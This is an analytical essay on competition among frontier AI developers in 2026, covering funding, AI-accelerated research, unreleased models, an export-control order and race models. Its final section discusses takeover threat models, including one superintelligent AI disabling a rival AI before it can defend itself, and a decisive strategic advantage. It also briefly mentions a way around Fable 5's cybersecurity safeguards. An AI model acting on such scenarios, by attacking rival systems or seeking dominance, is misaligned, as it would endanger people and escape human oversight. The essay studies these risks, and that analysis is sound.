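
| Company | Best-known founder | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI | 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the top five models scored 54 to 58 |
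| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, formerly of Google DeepMind | one open-weight model, far behind the leaders |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | no model, paper or product |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | no model, paper or product |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | no public model |

Thinking Machines also trailed companies that had much less money than the American leaders. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, scored 46 on the same version of the index with an open-weight model.

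The record looks worse than it is, because some of these companies aren't trying to build a better chatbot. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion to work on AI that isn't based on language models. Ineffable, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, may be looking for a different route to the same goal, since Silver's specialty is reinforcement learning. Safe Superintelligence has never planned to compete on ordinary products. A company that has released nothing has no score, so Safe Superintelligence could have a strong model that outsiders don't know about, though its computing budget makes that unlikely.

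Sutton's theory also assumes that entrants use the same methods as the leaders. A new method that needed far less computing would break that assumption, and several of these founders are pursuing one. But richer developers can adopt an efficient method and then apply more chips to it, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. A newcomer would probably need to keep its method secret for a year or more, or sell itself to a larger company.

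FutureSearch considers a sale likely in several cases. Its median forecast dates for a frontier model are October 2031 for Reflection and 2036 for Ineffable, though forecasts that far ahead are close to guesswork. So far, the most recent American company to get within six months of the frontier on the ECI is xAI, which was founded in 2023 and backed by the world's richest man.

### After the fall in AI shares

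Financing looked plentiful in the summer of 2026. In August, Epoch AI argued from a case study of Anthropic that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Then investors became nervous. The main index of chip stocks lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

OpenAI lowered its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion after some investors cut their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By early December it had raised about $11 billion (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*). Its annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as in September and nearly 20% below its plan. When asked about the slowdown, OpenAI pointed to its growing advertising and cybersecurity businesses (Forlini,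 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). It also postponed its stock market listing until 2027.

Anthropic went public during the same weeks, announcing on November 18 that it was selling its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) called the listing a major test for the AI boom. It became the largest in history and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). Including the sale of extra shares, Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the listing, and it raised another $26 billion privately at the same time. The total, about $118 billion, was more than ten times what OpenAI had raised in its round. The fall in AI shares did have some effect, since press reports before the listing had mentioned valuations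 of up to $2 trillion.

Investors were evidently still willing to fund frontier AI, but they had become much choosier about which developers they funded. This weakens the idea that similar access to money is a lasting cause of parity. Although OpenAI and Anthropic had similar computing power in late 2026, their prospects of paying for more in 2028 were very different.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February. At that rate, its $130 billion would last almost three years. If the burn doubled every year, the money would last until early 2028. A July investor presentation planned for $856 billion of computing and $278 billion in total cash burn, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). On that plan, OpenAI would need well over $100 billion more from investors or lenders. It might raise this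 easily after one very successful model, or it might have to cut its plans.

Anthropic is safer for now, but it has made the larger bet on continued growth. The new money brings its funds to roughly $240 to $250 billion, if its cash hasn't otherwise changed much since June. That is a little over half of the $441 billion it can't avoid paying. If demand for AI fell sharply, both companies would be in trouble at the same time, and Google and Meta would be in the best position to continue because of their advertising profits. The companies that rent out chips would have a strong reason to rescue their customers, because hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts depend on those customers.

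The money already in place seems enough to keep at least three American developers, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, at the frontier through 2027. Meta can be a fourth as long as Zuckerberg wants to pay for it. xAI is less certain, because its parent can earn steady income by renting chips to rivals instead of using them to train Grok.

A developer that ran short of compute or capital would probably not close. It could sell itself, as xAI did to SpaceX, or stop training the largest models and rely on revenue from its existing customers. Mistral still sells models that score 20 points behind the frontier. The number of AI companies could therefore keep growing while the number at the frontier falls.

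## What could let one developer pull away

The conditions that have kept several developers close could end. AI now does part of the work of AI research, so the leading developer might be able to use its better models to extend its lead. Companies hold back some of their strongest models, so a lead could also grow without outsiders noticing. In June 2026, the American government forced the top-ranked model off the market for almost three weeks. Since the 1980s, economists have studied what makes a small lead in a research race grow or disappear, and their economic models help in judging how much these events matter.

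### When a follower gives up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can end a race. In its simplest model, two companies want the same patent, and each one's chance of making the discovery on a given day rises with the time it has spent on research. The patent is worth enough to pay for one company's research but not for both.

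The company that started first always has more experience. If both continue, it will be the first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable even against a competitor. The second company would then be losing money against a rival with no reason to leave, so it would quit. Because both companies can foresee this, the second quits at the start, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first.

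This result holds only if the follower can't overtake the leader in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two situations where it can. If research has separate stages, a lucky follower can finish the first stage early and jump ahead. And if companies learn about each other's work only after a delay, a follower can speed up its work before the leader reacts.

Suppose two companies are racing for a patent worth $100 million. In each period a company can advance one step for $8 million or two steps for $20 million, and neither sees the other's choice until the period ends. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If the leader always took one step, the follower would take two and tie. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted the money it spent on the second step. So both have to be unpredictable. In the model's solution,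 the leader takes one step 40% of the time, the follower quits 76% of the time, and the follower draws level in about one case in ten. A follower that is two or more steps behind always quits. The sooner companies learn about their rivals' progress, the smaller the lead needed to make a follower quit.

### When the leader's advantage grows

AI developers race again with every new model, whereas a patent race ends with one winner. Vickers studied two companies competing for a series of improvements in *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985) and *The evolution of market structure when there is a sequence of innovations* (1986). He treated each race as an auction in which the company willing to pay more gets the improvement and becomes the leader, however far behind it was.

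How much each company will pay depends on how the companies compete for customers. The table gives an invented example of a single race, with profits in millions of dollars before research costs.

| | Profits if the laggard wins | Profits if the leader wins | Most the laggard would pay | Most the leader would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild competition | new leader 60, other 40 | leader 70, other 15 | 60 − 15 = 45 | 70 − 40 = 30 |
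| Price war | new leader 20, other 0 | leader 60, other 0 | 20 − 0 = 20 | 60 − 0 = 60 |

Under mild competition the laggard outbids the leader, so the two companies take turns in front, a pattern called leapfrogging. In a price war the leader has more to lose and wins every race, which is called increasing dominance. In both cases, the company that wins is the one whose victory produces the higher combined profit. Under mild competition, that profit is 100 if the laggard wins and 85 if the leader wins. In a price war, it is 60 if the leader wins and 20 if the laggard wins. Vickers proved that the companies alternate throughout a series of races if their combined profits are always higher when the gap between them is small. If the laggard always earns nothing, the leader keeps winning.

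Later work makes the prediction less definite. *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races* (Delbono, 1989) allows for improvements too small to put the winner in front, so a laggard may catch up only gradually. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993), both companies continually choose how hard to work, and the gap between them tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits after research costs. But in some cases the laggard works harder even though every other influence favors the leader.

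### Which assumptions fit AI

AI development since 2023 fits the conditions for leapfrogging fairly well. It has had distinct stages, such as the arrival of reasoning models, and developers often work on a model for months before rivals can see it. Companies that fall behind also keep earning. OpenAI's revenue was still growing fast in the third quarter of 2026, after Anthropic's had passed it. This looks more like mild competition than a price war, although price cuts could change that.

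None of these models includes a product that helps to invent its successor. Fudenberg and colleagues' simplest model comes closest, because a company's accumulated progress makes its next discovery more likely and a follower has no way to speed up. AI development may come to resemble that model as AI does more of the research. In practice, investors would decide when a follower quits, and they could stop funding it long before the race was over if they expected the leader to stay ahead.

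### Faster research at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, which gave a small METR team access to internal data for about 11 weeks ending in late October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks.

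*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team studied benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the old pace was 14 points a year and the new one is 28, AI assistance would account for about 11 of the extra 14 points.

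Other figures from Anthropic also suggest this. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It had also said that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. That doesn't mean they were doing eight times as much research, because researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret results.

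In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa worked out what the code figure implies about researchers' productivity. If code can't replace other work, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast to explain the increase, and researchers would be about 2.75 times as productive overall. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would now spend almost twice as much of their time coding and write only 4.2 times as much code per hour. Kwa concludes that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

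### Why doubling progress takes so much help

Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the developer uses it, and researchers improve only the efficiency. Suppose computing power and efficiency each add one unit of growth a year. To double the total to four units while computing power still adds one, efficiency has to add three, which means improving three times as fast.

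Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(research labor × computing for experiments)

If the computing power available for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's full range is four to nine times, and rises to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times.

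If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces it, the acceleration could compound. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. But if a tenfold gain in research labor only doubles the pace of progress, each further doubling will need an enormous improvement in the AI that does the research.

### How far to trust the estimate

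The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the trend includes other companies' models. Such estimates also depend on the starting date. In the spring, Anthropic used an internal version of the ECI to estimate that its pace had risen 1.9 times counting from Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times counting from Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. Anthropic's index may also favor the company's strengths. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that it contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's.

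Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

It helps METR's credibility that the result surprised its own staff. One prominent forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

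Anthropic's private view was also closer to METR's than its public statement was. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." In its private report, it estimated a factor just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

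Some speedup therefore seems likely, and twofold is a reasonable central guess for tasks with clear answers. There is much less evidence about open-ended work.

### What a speedup does to a three-month lead

Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and both have been improving by 14 ECI points a year, so the gap is 3.5 points. The leader's pace then doubles to 28 points a year. The table shows several possible positions a year later, with the lag measured at the leader's new pace. The last column uses Epoch's rough rule that a gain of 5 points doubles the length of task a model can complete.

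| What happens | Gap | Lag | Leader's task length compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double their pace on the same day | 3.5 points | 1.5 months | 1.6 times |
| The follower doubles its pace three months later | 7.0 points | 3.0 months | 2.6 times |
| The follower speeds up by only half | 10.5 points | 4.5 months | 4.3 times |
| The follower does not speed up | 17.5 points | 7.5 months | 11 times |

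For the last row, the leader gains 14 points more than the follower during the year:

3.5 + (28 − 14) = 17.5 points, and 17.5 ÷ 28 = 0.625 years, or 7.5 months

The second row is probably the most realistic version of an equal speedup. If a company's research speeds up once its own model is good enough to help, a follower will get the same speedup when it builds a model that good, three months later. The follower stays three months behind, but the capability gap doubles.

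Compounding progress would widen the gap further. If a company's pace doubled with every 14 points it gained, a follower that stayed three months behind would go from about 4 points behind to 17 within a year.

### Whether rivals are speeding up too

So far OpenAI seems to be keeping pace with Anthropic. In late November 2025, each company's best public model scored about 150 on the ECI. A year later, Parekh scored both companies at about 174, a gain of about 24 points, compared with the earlier trend of 14 a year. Epoch's change of method in November may have stretched the top of the scale, but it would have affected both.

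In mid-August 2026, Anthropic alone appeared to have sped up. Its best score had risen by 18 points in a year, compared with about 12 for OpenAI and 11 for Google. OpenAI's next two major models removed the difference between its gain and Anthropic's. Google's best score rose by about 13 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, which is close to the old pace, though Google released stronger models soon afterward.

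METR's lower estimate of 1.4 also fits with Anthropic's doubling being partly catch-up, since a company that starts behind the frontier and draws level has to improve faster than the frontier does. The whole field has also sped up together before. Epoch AI links the acceleration it found in 2024 to reasoning models, which several companies soon had.

Public scores can't show how much of OpenAI's gain came from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or a better method. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so a similar review of OpenAI and Google would be the most useful new evidence on whether AI is speeding up research equally at all three.

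### Models kept inside the company

A company can also be further ahead than its public scores suggest. Public scores depend on how long each company waits before releasing a model:

public lead = true lead − leader's delay + follower's delay

If the leader is three months ahead internally but holds its models back for five months, while the follower releases its own after two, the two companies look tied because the public lead is 3 − 5 + 2 = 0 months.

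Anthropic may have taken the lead before public scores showed it. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the general public. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the model scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best publicly scored model at the time. Opus 4.6 was 3.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch's scale. If Mythos Preview's gain carried over to that scale, it would have scored about 163 and led by more than four points, or almost four months. Anthropic took the public lead with Claude Fable 5, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview.

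That comparison sets Anthropic's unreleased model against OpenAI's released one, so it exaggerates Anthropic's advantage. OpenAI presumably already had some version of GPT-5.5 Pro in-house when Anthropic announced Mythos, because it released the model 16 days later. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71, which puts Mythos ahead by about a point, well within the error.

OpenAI also had an early version of o3 almost four months before releasing it, and reportedly had an early form of o1 ten months before that model's release. These delays of two to ten months are mostly longer than the zero to three months that have recently separated the top developers' public models, so a public ranking can't show which company is ahead internally.

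AI developers commonly delay releasing their models. METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The delays cancel out if every company waits about equally long, so the danger is that one company waits much longer than the others.

Unreleased models also affect estimates of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz says that including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate of the company's speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its earlier pace.

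A company can use a model for its own research without releasing it. A leader whose research was accelerating might decide that keeping its model private was worth more than the lost sales. But it would still need money for chips, so it would struggle to withhold every new model for long unless investors were willing to fund results the public could not see.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

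On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 took the lead, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic said that complying required it to disable both models for all its customers. Its other models stayed available.

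The Commerce Department issued the order under its national security powers over exports, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, the letter did not include a detailed explanation of the concern. The company believed the concern involved a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity work, such as finding software flaws, and described the problem as narrow. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

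On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to give foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

During those 19 days, the best model that Anthropic's customers could use was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored four points less than GPT-5.5 Pro. In practice, Anthropic fell overnight from first place to more than three months behind. The count of leaders does not show this because it includes any publicly scored model, even one that is temporarily unavailable. Counting only models that customers could use would add two lead changes, on June 12 and July 1, for a total of 11 by September instead of nine.

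This order held back the leader. A similar order against the leader's closest rivals would help the leader, and it could last much longer than 18 days. A government could also stop a company from selling a model but let its staff keep using it. The company would lose revenue, but its research could continue at full speed while rivals learned nothing from the model. The June order differed somewhat because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model, which would have slowed research at any company that relies on such employees.

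If intervention of this sort became lasting, the record of 2023 to 2026 would be a poor guide to the future. The lead changed in those years mainly because companies released better models, and a single official letter overrode that for almost three weeks.

### What would still hold a leader back

Shared limits on hardware are the strongest reason to doubt that one company will pull far ahead. In Cotra's formula, a company whose AI gives it twice as much research labor as a rival makes discoveries only about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. Growth in computing also contributes to progress and doesn't speed up, so the company's overall progress would be about 20 to 30% faster. If two companies started level and one improved 25% faster, it would be about two and a half months ahead after a year.

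Differences in computing power can offset differences in research speed. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 68% as much computing power as OpenAI. If both used the same share for experiments, Anthropic needed about 1.5 times OpenAI's research labor to make discoveries at the same rate. That handicap is shrinking as the two companies' capacity evens out. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further in the next year, so hardware may not prevent a breakaway.

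Ideas will probably keep leaking, but each month of delay will matter more. If a method takes four months to reach a rival, the inventor gains 4.7 points in that time at the old pace and 9.3 at double the pace. AI could shorten the delay by helping rivals reproduce what they hear about. But if AI agents run most of the experiments, a researcher who changes jobs may know less about what the old employer learned. Anthropic thinks the details are worth protecting, and told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

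A leader may also choose to slow down, as Anthropic did in November when it delayed its next large training run.

### Who might lead next

The record gives a crude base rate for forecasting the leader. On 59% of the days between March 2023 and the start of September 2025, the company at the top of the ECI was also at the top exactly a year later. In every such case, that company was OpenAI. On the 146 days in that period when Anthropic or Google led, a different company was in front a year later.

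That favors OpenAI, but for most of that period people did nearly all the research, and OpenAI had an advantage in computing power and money that it has since lost. Anthropic now also has the best-documented speedup. A fair guess is that the two companies have about equal chances of leading at the end of 2027, with Google less likely to lead and Meta or xAI unlikely to.

The chance that one of them will be far ahead is harder to estimate. If two companies started level, one would have to double its pace while the other kept to the old pace to be six months ahead after a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have sped up already. The uncertainty grows quickly after the first year. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that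 happens, a lead of a few months then could matter far more than any lead since the one OpenAI had with GPT-4.

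## What several close rivals would mean for AI risk

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still within a few months of each other when AI becomes far more powerful, many people would find it reassuring that no one company could impose its will on everyone else. But close rivals also have less time to spend on safety, and none of them can slow the race much by stopping alone.

### The case for a balance of power

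The hopeful argument needs five things to be true:

1. Several developers will have AI of similar strength when it first becomes very dangerous.
2. If one company or its AI does something dangerous, the others will notice.
3. The others will want to stop it, and won't just copy it.
4. They will be able to defend themselves and everyone else in time.
5. Their own AIs will not have the same fault.

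In a 2007 talk at Stanford, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described an early version of the idea that AIs could police each other. He wanted a large population of AIs and people to live under a shared constitution. People would think too slowly to police the AIs, so the AIs would have to monitor each other, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the rules. A reader transcribed part of the talk in the comments below *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

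Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, supported the first premise in a section he wrote for KatjaGrace's guide. He argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and that it usually sells the technology, which is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that to outcompete everyone else, a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive, the equivalent of a $10 trillion budget. He thought that unlikely. Budgets have grown a lot since then. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, so a 250-fold gain would now be enough to reach the same $10 trillion.

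Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-directed AI will probably be among the best defenses against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The polarity problem* that several superintelligent AIs would be safer than one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many AIs coexist, about a tenth of them will be on people's side, and people could gain more influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. They admit that the AIs might instead fight each other for a long time, with people as civilian casualties.

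They also model whether more than one AI would survive. The first AI to become capable enough tries to disable the second, which tries to prepare a defense. The first one succeeds if:

attack time < lag + defense time

With a lag of 90 days and a defense that takes 30 days, the second AI survives only if an attack takes more than 120 days. If an attack takes ten days, the second AI has to be less than ten days behind. By that standard, developers three months apart are not close. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think it likely that an attack would take less time than either the lag or the defense, so they expect their preferred outcome to be hard to reach.

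More rivals would reduce the risk, because the first AI would have to defeat each of them. Uncertainty about which AI is ahead would also reduce it. An AI that may be behind has more reason to defend itself than to attack, since a stronger rival could strike first.

### The speed of the final advance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the importance of a lead depends on how quickly AI advances from about as capable as a person to far beyond anyone. He asked whether one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of an edge in technology and other resources to dominate the world. According to KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter, he thought a faster advance would widen the gap between the first project and the next.

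In past races for important technologies, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, for example, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. If the final advance in AI took a few days, a leader one month ahead would finish it before its closest rival started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

The cases in between are harder to judge because the advance may speed up as it goes. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to reach the point where its AI makes most of the improvements to itself, and three more to get far beyond human ability. A leader that starts six months ahead finishes three months before its rival reaches the nine-month point. If the lead is three months, about the most that has recently separated the top developers' public models, the leader finishes just as its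 rival reaches that point. A three-month lead could therefore be decisive even though both companies were in the final advance together for nine months.

How much a three-month lead is worth depends on how quickly AI is improving at the time. Suppose that a leader's output doubles at regular intervals and that a follower is on the same path three months later:

| Time for output to double | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
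|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 2 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| One week | about 8,000 times |

If output doubles once a year, a follower could cancel out the lead with about 20% more of everything else, but the lead is probably decisive if output doubles every week. For Anthropic to make the 250-fold gain within three months, its output would have to double about every 11 days. No public measurement from 2026 comes close to that rate. By Epoch's rough rule, the length of tasks the best models can complete had been doubling about every four months.

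Christiano agrees with Bostrom that a very fast jump could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world. They disagree mainly about how likely such a jump is. Christiano also thinks that if one company came to dominate the economy, others would be more likely to seize its assets by force than the reverse.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could come to dominate even without a sudden jump. He uses "soft takeoff" to mean roughly a change like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. At that speed, a three-month lead would equal 2.5 to 25 years of industrial progress, and a country whose weapons were 25 years out of date would be in serious trouble. Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of the post's key arguments was importantly flawed, and offered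 an improved version. One reason for doubt is that spying and copying might speed up too, shrinking a three-month lead to a few weeks.

### When caution costs speed

Close rivals may also take more risks while developing powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

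A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The value of μ sets how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, the least able team can tie with the most able one by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps all of its own.

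Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for itself, given what the others choose. Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

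(s × e) ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each one is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to hurt it, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same. If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

If every team knows every other team's ability, the ablest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second:

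s = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to reduce its own safety and overtake. When e is 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe, while one that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2. This is a serious problem for the hopeful argument, because it makes closeness the cause of the danger. Adding teams reduces the average lead, from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five.

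The table gives the chance of disaster for an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Teams are safest when they don't know any team's ability, including their own. More teams usually add to the danger, except when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer.

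Real AI developers are somewhere between the last two rows, because they know a lot about each other's public models and much less about unreleased ones.

### What the race model leaves out

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, when μ is 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from zero to 50% for two teams that know nothing. The direction of each effect is more useful than its size, but even the direction depends on some strong simplifications.

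The model's most important assumption is that the first powerful AI ends the race, so rivals can't expose its faults or defend against it afterward. This rules out most of the argument that having several close rivals makes AI safer. The model therefore shows what harm close rivals might cause if those checks don't work, but not whether the checks would fail.

In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a careless company in third place might cause one. The model also treats the teams' abilities as independent. Real AI developers learn from each other, which keeps their abilities close together, so a leader's margin for caution may be smaller than the model implies.

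Amodei disputes the assumption that safety only slows a company down. He describes a "Race to the Top," in which developers compete to be responsible. When people choose Anthropic over other companies because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If that is right, a team that improves its safety also gains some ability by attracting better staff, and the pressure to cut corners is weaker than in the model.

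Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes others race harder, and that its safety standards are still far too low. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a company that leads sets a stronger example but also speeds up the whole field.

### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, which means how well its behavior fits human values and intentions. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic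 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would wait longer if necessary.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all of Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks, it would lose half of a three-month lead.

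But the delay covers only pretraining, and the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. The same group's estimates suggest that this could matter more than the training delay:

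| Measure, if a developer kept to it throughout the rapid advance | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait. For now, Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version only as an experiment.

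The training delay is weak evidence that a company in a close race would give up much for safety, because Anthropic may have given up very little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a real sacrifice.

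One company can do little to slow a close race. If the leader stopped completely, progress at the frontier would pause only until the next developer caught up. That pause would last about three months with a three-month lead, but would have been close to zero in late November, when OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level on the ECI. A company with a year's lead could spend most of that year on safety without losing first place. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

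Dearnaley also explained why a worried company might keep going. Suppose it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By its own estimate, dropping out would double the risk of a bad outcome, from 20% to 40%. But its rival may believe the same about itself, in which case neither company would stop alone, even if both would prefer to slow down together.

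### Whether five developers are five checks

Similar models may fail in similar ways, which would undermine the hopeful argument's last premise. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, in which about a tenth of a large group of AIs share human values, works only if each AI's values are more or less independent of the others'.

With five separate draws at 10% each, the chance that at least one AI shares human values is:

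1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

If all five AIs succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10%, the same as for a single AI. If they are equally likely to be linked in this way or independent, the chance is about 25%, which is lower than for three independent AIs. There may also be fewer than five close rivals. On average, only about two American developers have been within three months of the frontier since September 2024, and the chance for two independent AIs is 19%.

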